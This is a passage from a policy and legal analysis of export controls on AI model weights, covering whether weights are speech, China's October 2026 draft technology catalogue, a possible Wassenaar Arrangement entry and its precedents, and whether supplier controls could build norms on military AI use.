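The encryption precedent is therefore a good guide to published weights and a weaker one to closed weights. Once a strong open model exists, officials are restricting American suppliers of something foreigners already have, as the State Department was in 1995. Before then, the control depends on strong models being scarce, which lasts only until open models catch up with closed ones.

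### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein and Junger both concerned source code, and Rozenshtein argues that they do not help someone who wants to distribute weights. People write source code partly for other people to read. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading, and they serve mainly to make a computer do something. He compares them to object code, which courts since the Bernstein district court have avoided treating as protected expression. He also borrows legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply to the Junger court, that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works but is still not speech.

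Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which may have some protection, and replies that their main use is still as instructions. Researchers who study how models work internally might disagree, since they study the weights themselves. These researchers are few compared with the people who simply run the model, but a court could find that a ban on sharing weights among researchers restricts scientific exchange.

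He concedes that a limit on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech. He thinks this seldom matters, because most users can reach a model through the cloud. That answer fails if the government also restricts hosted access, as it did with Fable 5. He also concedes that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win if its interest was important and the restriction was no broader than necessary.

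Others are similarly divided over how the First Amendment applies to weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that weights should not receive First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends restricting the transfer of weights when the developer cannot certify that a model is reasonably safe, arguing that the restriction targets dangerous capabilities rather than ideas. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are pure speech and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling need and is as narrow as workable. Just Security's *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) concludes that the Supreme Court's rulings leave little room for regulating open weights.

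Export controls on weights might survive even if courts accepted that weights are speech. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit accepted that the code was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the code did. A control on weights could similarly survive if officials showed that a model had dangerous abilities. A control based on nationality would be harder to defend, since an American can misuse the same file.

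The legal position also depends on whether a developer transfers weights privately or publishes them. Requiring a licence to send a confidential file to one foreign company looks like ordinary trade regulation, because the developer is not addressing the public. Requiring a licence to publish is closer to a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which US courts usually presume to be unconstitutional. The State Department claimed this power in 2013, when it told a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take down files for a 3D-printed pistol until officials had decided whether posting them required approval. The group sued, an appeals court refused to block the department while the case proceeded, and the two sides settled in 2018. Developers of open models could not assume that the munitions rules would be as lenient on publication as the EAR are.

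Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The standard model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a state film censorship board to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and bear the burden of proof there. Courts also expect a licensing law to contain clear standards, so that officials cannot deny licenses to people they dislike.

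Neither existing export system meets these requirements:

| Safeguard | Munitions rules | Dual-use rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds for refusal | The State Department may refuse whenever it finds this "advisable" | Published review policies, which may presume denial |
| Prompt decision | No binding deadline for a licence | 90 days on paper, with pauses |
| Review by a court | None for the listing itself | Mostly limited to constitutional claims and excess of legal power |
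| Burden of proof | On the applicant | On the applicant |

Building in the safeguards would help even if courts later decided that weights are not speech. With them, Anthropic could have learned in June 2026 what standard it had failed to meet, and a judge could have examined the evidence within days. The main difficulty is that much of the evidence would be secret. The National Security Agency's threshold for risky models is classified, so the government would have to show a judge material that the developer's lawyers might not be allowed to see. Testing also takes time. The executive order of June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days with a new model, and if a court demanded a decision much sooner, officials would have to base it on incomplete tests.

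## China's 2026 draft controls on model weights

China proposed its own control on frontier weights in October 2026, a month before the United States removed ECCN 4E091. The proposal is a draft revision of a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The new entries will not take effect until the government publishes a final version, but since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft.

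### The draft catalogue and the registration duty

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the export control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The AI group covers large models, agents (systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks), computing clusters and information processing. A ministry spokesperson said that, across all three fields, China would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26, according to a transcript from the state broadcaster (CCTV News, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for the final catalogue.

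The catalogue comes under the Foreign Trade Law, while China licenses arms and dual-use items under the Export Control Law of 2020. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, they added recommendation algorithms, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale. In practice a restricted entry works much like a US dual-use entry, because the exporter needs a licence.

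The registration duty runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses one for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. It must identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the deal's value. The duty also covers exports already under way. Each company decides for itself whether its technology fits the draft. The Ministry of Commerce can require registration in other situations by notice, which gives it some of the flexibility BIS has with is-informed letters.

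Registration differs from a licence because the announcement sets no grounds for refusal and no waiting period. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates that report to 22 October, so the process took six days at most. The article calls the result an "approval", which overstates what the companies needed, and adds that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models.

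### Which models the draft restricts

The thresholds are in an annex to the announcement. According to the Chinese magazine South Reviews, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations of computation
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the ten best in the world

The business news outlet Caixin (2026) also reports the limit of 2 trillion parameters. The draft refers to core technology, whereas ECCN 4E091 named a model's parameters. But the ministry treats installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, and installing it there requires sending the weights.

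South Reviews applies the tests to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine places it in the world's top ten, so it would meet the ranking test.

Combining the tests makes up for some of their individual weaknesses, since the ranking test can catch a small model that performs unusually well. But South Reviews does not say who would compile the ranking or which benchmarks would count. A model's rank could also depend on whether officials count each version separately. The risk consultancy AKE's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed K3 third among model families on several composite benchmarks. K3 would rank lower if every version of every American model were counted separately. A model would also stop being covered as competitors overtook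 it, unless it still met the size or computation test.

The draft would also control models based on their training data, regardless of their size. Chinese law puts data that bears on national security and the lifelines of the economy in a top class called core data, with "important data" below it. The draft would prohibit exports of a model that provides services after training on core data, and restrict exports of one trained on important data. For example, if officials classed detailed plans of the national power grid as core data, a company could not export even a small model trained on them, but it could export a model a hundred times larger trained on public web pages if it had a licence. The reasoning resembles the argument that exporting weights trained on a US fighter's radar measurements may amount to exporting the measurements.

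Agent systems have separate performance thresholds, and a system is restricted if it meets any one of three sets, which cover planning, teamwork and tool use. It meets the teamwork thresholds if it runs at least 60 agents at once, finishes within twice the time a single agent needs, and reaches 85 per cent consistency. It meets the tool-use thresholds if it handles at least 200 tools and chooses the right one at least 90 per cent of the time.

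The draft would also restrict agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. To be covered, an agent must control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90 per cent of people at standard games, among other conditions. South Reviews regards this as a control on military technology. The restriction could also cover the decision engines behind game-playing systems from the Chinese companies Tencent and NetEase, although the companies could still sell the games.

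The draft would prohibit, rather than just restrict, exports of high-performance agents that serve specially or mainly in critical national infrastructure, defence or core government work. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes these as agents that serve China's own infrastructure, defence and government. On that reading, the ban protects Chinese state systems from foreigners who might study or copy them, but would do little to stop a foreign army from buying an ordinary Chinese agent under licence and adapting it. Yuyuan Tantian describes a broader principle, that the strictness of the control depends on where a technology is used and whom it serves.

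The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The two are hard to separate in a general-purpose model, because a model that finds a flaw can often write the code to exploit it, as Fable 5 did in the case that led to the US directive of June 2026. The ban will not cover most frontier models if officials apply it only to purpose-built attack tools, but applying it to any model with strong hacking skills could stop developers from exporting their best general-purpose models.

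The remaining AI entries concern the hardware and software used to build models. They cover technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator chips and the design of advanced processors and memory. According to South Reviews, Chinese companies could still sell finished chips abroad but would need a licence to sell the designs.

### What counts as a transfer

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Access through an API, app, website or subscription service does not count, even if the underlying model is restricted. China has settled in advance the question that the US Commerce Department left open in June, when it demanded a licence for access to hosted models.

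Suppose the catalogue is in force and Moonshot has trained a closed model with 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot would need no licence to let a bank in Jakarta query the model over the internet. It would need a licence to put the weights on its own cloud servers in Singapore, but officials promise to grant that licence almost at once. If the bank wanted a copy for its own servers, Moonshot would have to make an ordinary application, which officials could refuse.

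"Lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the control. This exclusion goes further than the one for APIs, because the smaller model's weights do leave China. The ministry's published answers do not define "lightweight". A developer that distils most of a restricted model's capability into a small model could perhaps send the small one abroad freely, unless that model met the ranking test.

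Weights that a Chinese company trains abroad may fall outside the test because they were never in China. The company would still have to export its training methods, but the draft offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips may bring more training back to China, which would put more weights under Beijing's control.

The draft also covers takeovers, because selling a company can transfer restricted technology abroad. This provision owes much to the case of Manus, an AI agent that Chinese developers launched in early 2025. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the US company Meta announced that it would buy the business for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and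 Manus announced in August that the deal was over. According to South Reviews, the case pushed officials to write more formal controls. Under the draft, officials could cite a listed technology before a similar deal was signed.

### Publishing weights under the draft

The draft does not cover model weights or other technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time would be an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as, in effect, permission on filing.

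The new control does not cover Kimi K3, despite its size, because Moonshot released it in July. It also does not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, or the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to give a foreign customer a copy.

GLM-5.3 is a closer case. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights, from the developer Z.ai, could be downloaded while the draft was open for comment. If Z.ai published them before 16 October, the draft does not cover them. If it published them later and the model met one of the tests, Z.ai probably had to register first. The announcement does not list open release as something that requires registration, but an open licence authorises people abroad to use the technology, and DeepSeek and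 MiniMax registered before their open releases.

In practice this is a single, and for now light, check on the first publisher. Easy publication weakens the rest of the control, because the bank in Jakarta could download a model as soon as Moonshot published it, even if officials had just refused the bank a private copy. A developer that disliked the licensing process could avoid most of it by publishing its weights.

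The automatic licence still gives Beijing a legal step before a developer can release its weights, and Washington has no equivalent. Officials could later move large models from automatic to ordinary review without changing the thresholds. An automatic licence also seems useless for prohibited technology. A developer whose model had trained on core data could not lawfully publish it, and probably could not avoid the ban by publishing first and then claiming the exclusion for public technology.

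### From closed-door talks to a tiered system

Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, open and closed, since June 2026, according to *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Nothing had been settled, but the newsletter advised readers not to assume that open releases would continue.

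Reuters reported the discussions on 7 July. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, interpreted them as mirroring the US restrictions on Anthropic's models and as a sign of concern about Chinese models' hacking abilities. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year, so the US directive of 12 June may have hastened the work but was probably not the only reason it began. Lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that officials changed some AI entries after companies raised concerns. Those companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

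Beijing has strong reasons to keep weights open. Jamestown's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that the four biggest American technology firms spent $350 billion or more on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals combined spent under $40 billion. China cannot match American hardware, so it lets developers around the world improve its models, which offsets some of the effect of US chip controls. But the government also wants control. Webster traces Xi Jinping's pairing of openness and security to a 2014 declaration that each depends on the other.

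The draft follows this tiered approach. Most models can go abroad freely. For a restricted model, an open release needs only a filing, while a private copy needs a full licence. Sensitive agents and models trained on core data cannot leave at all. These are the only models to which the draft applies the strictest option from the summer, which was to keep the best models at home.

### Beijing's reasons and outside readings

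The ministry gave safety as its main reason for the AI entries, arguing that malicious-code technology could help attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. It also described the revision as routine, in line with international practice and not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts in Global Times stressed the outflow of core technology, since China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it.

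The safety argument explains the ban on malicious-code technology but much less of the rest of the draft. Solar cell manufacturing poses no risk of an AI system escaping human control, although the ministry points to military uses of solar power. Automatically granting licences to publish general-purpose models would make little sense if officials feared their misuse. Protecting Chinese companies' advantages better explains the entries on chip designs, private copies and foreign takeovers.

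Foreign accounts also emphasise competition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its rivalry with Washington. South Reviews, from the Chinese side, says that a list of controlled technologies strengthens China's position in international talks on AI. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes officials and experts who see no conflict between protecting technology and staying open to trade. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that foreign businesses risk losing access to key technologies. That risk is greatest for companies that want to run unpublished Chinese models on their own servers.

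### Comparison with the US rule of January 2025

| Feature | US rule, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Other tests | None | 2 trillion parameters; world top ten; sensitive training data |
| Military purpose | Not part of the entry | Ban on high-performance agents serving mainly in defence |
| Already published weights | Not covered | Not covered |
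| First publication | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Access through an API | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Usually no application, but strict security conditions | Automatic licence on the company's own cloud |
| Private copy for a foreign company | Depended on its headquarters | Ordinary licence |
| Favoured countries | 18, plus the United States | No list; easier terms for members of one organisation |
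| Models trained abroad | Covered if made with US-controlled chips | Probably not covered |
| Status | Never enforced; removed November 2026 | Draft, with registration in force |

Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with US policy, which it says sorts countries by sensitivity and political camp. The contrast is fair for the thresholds, since an American and a Malaysian company would face the same entries. But the ministry also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. If many states join, membership could in effect become a list of favoured partners.

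The draft gives companies the least guidance on licence review. BIS published its presumptions, so an Indian company could see that it would probably be refused. The Chinese ministries have explained which exports qualify for automatic licences but not how they will decide the rest. Until they do, a foreign customer that wants a private copy of a restricted model cannot tell whether its nationality, business or military links will count against it.

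## Putting weights on the Wassenaar list

The American entry of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026 are national rules. An entry on the dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement would commit 42 states to require export licenses for the same weights. No government was publicly known to have proposed one by early December 2026, and Russia could block any proposal. A more realistic route may be for a smaller group of states to adopt matching controls without Russia, as they have done for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

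### How an item gets listed

A member state first proposes text. Technical experts from the members argue over the wording during the year, mainly about whether an entry would catch the militarily useful version of a product without burdening civilian trade. The agreed text goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually held in December. The new list is then published, and each government has to write it into national law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Members negotiate in private, so a government could have raised model weights without outsiders knowing.

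Every member has to agree to add weights to the list, so one objection stops a proposal. The same rule applies to deletions and threshold changes.

Listing an item obliges members to require a licence for its export, but each member decides whether to grant one. France could approve the export of listed weights to a bank in Jakarta after the United States had refused a similar request. Members report certain refusals to one another, which makes it harder for one member to undercut another's refusal unnoticed. The arrangement has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies on security agreements, and its members apply the controls differently.

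The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and every EU state except Cyprus. China, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states are not members. Taiwan is the only non-member among the 18 partners that the US rule of January 2025 favoured. None of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 for their risk of diverting chips is a member.

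According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a state that wants to join must make arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation agreements and run effective export controls. The existing members must also agree, so China could not join without American consent. Israel and Singapore are not members, but both base their own control lists on Wassenaar's. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), head of the arrangement's secretariat, called the lists a public good that any country may use and said the arrangement holds regular talks with 45 non-member states.

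### What a weights entry would need

The list already covers some AI models, but only specialised ones. Kolja Brockmann, who studies export controls at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that a model may count as software or as technology. Software without its own entry is controlled if it was specially designed or modified for a listed product. Technology is controlled if it is "required" for the product to reach its listed performance. A model trained to interpret the signals of a listed sonar might meet one of these criteria, but a general-purpose chatbot would meet neither. Members can also require licences for unlisted items under catch-all rules, for example if the buyer wants them for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

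A weights entry would therefore need a parameter of its own. BIS's old threshold of 10^26 training operations is the obvious starting point, especially as the Chinese draft uses the same number. But the arrangement moves slowly. If a member proposed the threshold in January 2027 and the plenary accepted it that December, the entry might not reach EU law until November 2028, since the European Union took almost a year to put the 2025 decisions into its own list. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will by then be about 16 times larger than when the threshold was proposed, and the entry will cover many ordinary models. Raising the threshold would again need every member's consent, and a member that wanted to burden American and European developers could refuse.

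Drafters would also have to choose where to put weights on the list, which divides products into categories and then into groups such as equipment, software and technology.

| Place on the list | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Category 4 (computers), as software | Treats weights as something a computer loads and uses | The list defines software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, and weights are numbers |
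| Category 4, as technology | Follows the American entry ECCN 4E091 | Technology is normally controlled through a listed product, so the entry would have to name the weights themselves |
| Category 5, Part 2 (information security) | Removes an exemption for software sold at retail | The category is about encryption and ways of defeating it, and a general-purpose model is designed for neither |

Category 4 already controls the technology required to develop any software it lists. If members listed weights as software rather than technology, they could inadvertently also control unpublished training methods, including what a researcher explains to a foreign colleague over the phone. That might please officials who worry about algorithmic secrets, but it would be a much broader control than one on files.

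### The exemption for the public domain

Two general notes at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) apply to almost all the entries that follow. The General Technology Note exempts public-domain technology and basic scientific research from control. The General Software Note exempts public-domain software, as well as software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without much help from the supplier.

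"In the public domain" means much the same here as "published" in the EAR, and copyright does not count as a restriction, so weights published under a permissive licence clearly qualify. The retail exemption matters less because frontier developers do not sell copies of their best weights at retail, but it could cover a smaller model that comes with a laptop or phone.

Members have narrowed these notes before. They excluded software in the information-security part of the list from the retail exemption because they wanted to keep control of strong encryption in ordinary commercial products. They kept the public-domain exemption in both general notes without exceptions, even for encryption.

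An entry for closed weights could work within the public-domain rule, but it would have the same gap as the American and Chinese texts. An entry that also covered the first publication of weights would need a new exception to that rule. The United States would be unlikely to sponsor such an entry, since it exempted open models from its own pre-release reviews in August 2026. Even with a sponsor, Wassenaar would be poorly suited to it, because each government would license its own developers' releases, and a model published in one lenient country would be available in the other 41.

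### The intrusion-software entry of 2013

The arrangement has already tried to control a kind of software that both attackers and defenders need. In the early 2010s, European companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and Gamma, which sold FinFisher, supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Britain proposed a control, and the plenary adopted it in December 2013.

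The entry defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems and software that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, which ends up on the victim's phone.

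Security researchers objected mostly to the last part. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product usually writes code to prove it and sends the company an explanation, which can also count as technology for developing intrusion software. The public-domain exemption did not help, because responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. They might therefore have needed a licence to report a flaw privately to the company, even though they could have published it to everyone, including criminals, without one.

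The dispute peaked in May 2015, when BIS proposed to put the entry into US law. Its draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and it presumed denial for applications to export products using undisclosed flaws. Google said it would have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. HP dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. BIS received nearly 300 comments, most of them hostile, and the United States went back to Vienna to renegotiate the entry.

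Members narrowed the entry in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as well as tools that only deliver authorised updates, and tied the software control more closely to commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States adopted the revised version in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

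The evidence on what the entry achieved is mixed. It gave governments a legal hold over their spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But governments have mostly approved exports. Seventeen EU countries had granted 317 licences for surveillance technology since 2014 and refused 14, according to figures that the Dutch news site De Correspondent and its partners obtained in 2017. A Carnegie Endowment study by Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot (2023) counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from private companies since 2011, 56 of which had used suppliers based in Israel or connected to it. Israel controls spyware exports, and its officials approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus. These approvals show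 that a common list entry does little where the exporting government wants the sale to happen, though the figures leave out any sales the licensing requirement deterred because companies expected a refusal and never applied.

Listing weights raises some of the same difficulties. An entry based on hacking ability would cover the models that defenders use to find flaws, just as the 2013 entry covered defenders' code. An entry based on training compute would avoid arguments about what counts as an attack tool, but it would still need something like the 2017 exemption because developers share unreleased models in confidence with foreign safety testers. Without one, a developer would need a licence to share its weights with a British laboratory for testing, but not to publish them untested.

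### The deadlock since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made consensus much harder to reach. Russia has blocked new dual-use listings since that year, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The European Commission blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes in 2024. The other members cannot outvote Russia, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member.

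Members still agree on small technical updates. In December 2025 the plenary clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic materials, and it deleted some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. An entry for frontier weights would be harder to agree on because it would mainly protect an American lead. Russia has no comparable developers and would be among the buyers most likely to be refused, so it has strong reason to oppose the entry. The next plenary, which also marks the arrangement's 30th anniversary, was due in Vienna in December 2026.

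### Matching controls without Russia

Governments that could not get new technologies added to the Wassenaar list began to write the same text into their own laws. Spain did so in 2023, followed in 2024 by countries including Britain, France, Canada, Japan and the United States. The controls covered technologies including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. They set identical limits for quantum computers, starting at 34 working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with a low enough error rate. The governments did not publish their reasoning, but they are very unlikely to have chosen such an unusual number independently.

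The American version, which BIS issued in September 2024, gives other governments an incentive to copy the control, because doing so gets them easier access to American products. Under a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, companies can ship listed items without applying for a licence if BIS judges that the destination country has equivalent controls.

Separate national lists meant that an exporter could need a licence in one EU country but not in its neighbour. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the states that had introduced their own lists. The EU regulation allows a government to apply another member's national list to its own exporters, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission publishes a compilation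 of the lists for this purpose. This power helps only if officials notice the shipment and tell the exporter.

The Commission went further in 2025 and put the blocked items on the common EU list. The regulation lets it amend the list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes or under treaties. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) treats these commitments as sufficient, even though the arrangement itself had not added the items. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which cites the Financial Times, this was the first time since the invasion that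 the Commission had acted without international consensus.

The list took effect on 15 November 2025, less than six months after the states made their commitment. Britain adopted similar entries a month later. Both sets of entries use item numbers in the 500s for controls that have no Wassenaar equivalent, so exporters can recognise them.

The EU used the method again in 2026. Its latest list, in force since 20 November, has additions including more chipmaking equipment and some software libraries for information security, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the customs-software company AEB. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the list also covers some integrated circuits for advanced computing. Neither article mentions model weights.

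### Whether weights could go the same way

The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU states could legally adopt matching controls on weights without Russia's consent. If they agreed on a definition, they could probably have the controls in force within a year. BIS could offer a licence exception to governments that joined.

The states that adopted quantum and chip controls, however, had their own technology to control. American chip restrictions on China depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls "key compute producer states". If the Netherlands did not restrict its chipmaking machines, American controls would be much weaker. Closed frontier weights, by contrast, come overwhelmingly from a few US companies, which US law already covers wherever they store the files. A German control would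 apply mostly to copies on American companies' servers in Germany. It would let German customs officers investigate an unlawful transfer and would cover any future German developer, but it would cut off few current sources of supply.

Washington would also have to take the lead again, because the Bureau of Industry and Security removed ECCN 4E091 and allies now have no US control to match. The EU route needs the agreement of all 27 member states, so France could block a control that burdened Mistral, whose business includes installing models on customers' own servers.

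The remaining difficulty is that a group of America's allies could not restrict the open models that Chinese developers publish. Matching controls would therefore become outdated as quickly as American controls alone.

### Proposals for an entry or a supplier group

People who write about international AI controls often mention Wassenaar, but few propose listing frontier weights there. Brockmann suggests new items at Wassenaar or EU level for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would help exporters classify training data and models. These items would control a model because of its particular function. A frontier model that can recognise faces among many other tasks might be covered, depending on whether the entry required models to be specially designed for that use.

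*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Wassenaar Arrangement as a possible starting point for coordination on AI training chips while binding treaties are out of reach, but says any such scheme would have to become much stronger to be effective. The 2025 paper on an "NPT for AI" (a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) uses Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as models for a non-proliferation regime that would build on existing chip controls, alongside an AI partnership led by the United States and its allies. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup, not an overhaul* makes a more modest proposal for agreed thresholds of model risk and pre-vetted licences among trusted partners.

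A supplier group without Russia would resemble CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced. CoCom had 17 members, all allied with the United States or close to it, and each could veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc. It worked because its members agreed about the threat and made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted. A new committee could include most of the makers of advanced chips. It would also include the makers of the best closed models, but not the makers of the best open ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted both Russia and China, which makes its guidelines harder to evade but also to tighten.

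The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls related to chemical and biological weapons, deserves more attention than these proposals give it. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), its membership is almost identical to Wassenaar's, though Russia belongs only to Wassenaar. The group already lists software and technology as well as chemicals and equipment, so its members could discuss controls on models that give real help with making a pathogen. Such controls would be based on a danger that nearly all governments accept, but they would not cover models whose main military value lies in planning or hacking.

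No government has publicly proposed a Wassenaar entry for frontier weights, and the arrangement had not adopted one by its December 2025 plenary. No government has founded an AI supplier group that licenses weights either.

### Objections from Europe, allies and non-members

European governments objected to the American rule of January 2025 because it split the single market by favouring only ten EU states. On the day of the announcement, the Commission expressed concern about the limits on chip exports to some member states, and Poland, which was outside the favoured group, protested separately. A common EU entry for weights would avoid the split, since most listed items move between member states without a licence. It would also prevent Europe from accepting a control that put France and Poland in different tiers.

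Other allies worry about relying on the United States, since their companies lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability and export controls, points out that the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left the underlying US legal powers in place. An ally that adopted a matching control would help Washington restrict others, with no promise that it would not be cut off itself. It could ask for guaranteed access in return, as the 2024 licence exception offers for quantum equipment, but a licence exception is a regulation that BIS can change.

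India's position makes an agreed text harder to reach. India is a Wassenaar member, so any new entry needs its consent, but Indian companies faced a presumption of denial under the 2025 rule. A list entry contains no country tiers. Those would come later in other members' licensing policies, over which India has no say, so India would be agreeing to an entry that a later American government could use against Indian buyers.

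States outside the arrangement have even less influence. A weights entry would give the five countries with extra American chip requirements a second set of rules they had no part in writing. China has long argued that such regimes deny technology to developing countries for political reasons. In 2021 it won a UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful use of technology that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies opposed it. Beijing's own draft control weakens China's complaint, since a Brazilian company that wants a private copy of a restricted Chinese model would also have to wait for a foreign official's decision.

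## Whether controlling supply can create norms on military use

Shared export controls on frontier model weights would let exporting states decide who receives a model. They could also lead to norms on military use, if the states that license weights together came to agree on what armies should not do with them. Older supplier groups give this idea only weak support, because they have worked best where a treaty already banned or limited the weapon, and no treaty deals specifically with military AI.

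### From a licence to a norm

A control on weights could grow into a military norm in five steps:

1. Exporting states agree that frontier weights are sensitive and describe them in a common list entry.
2. Officials attach conditions to licences, for example that the buyer will not use the weights in weapons that choose their own targets.
3. Governments tell one another which applications they have refused.
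4. Exporters come to expect the same restraint from every buyer, and buyers come to see it as normal.
5. The exporting states accept that restraint for their own armed forces.

Supplier groups routinely agree on lists of controlled items and tell each other which exports they have refused, but most have done no more than that. A group can operate for decades while agreeing only on who should not have an item, without its members ever agreeing on which uses of it are unacceptable for everyone.

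### The record of earlier controls

| Supplier group | Started | Rule on the weapon itself | Whether suppliers accept the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | A treaty bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons | Not the five recognised nuclear powers |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | No treaty | No |
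| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Separate treaties on a few items, such as landmines | Only members that joined those treaties |

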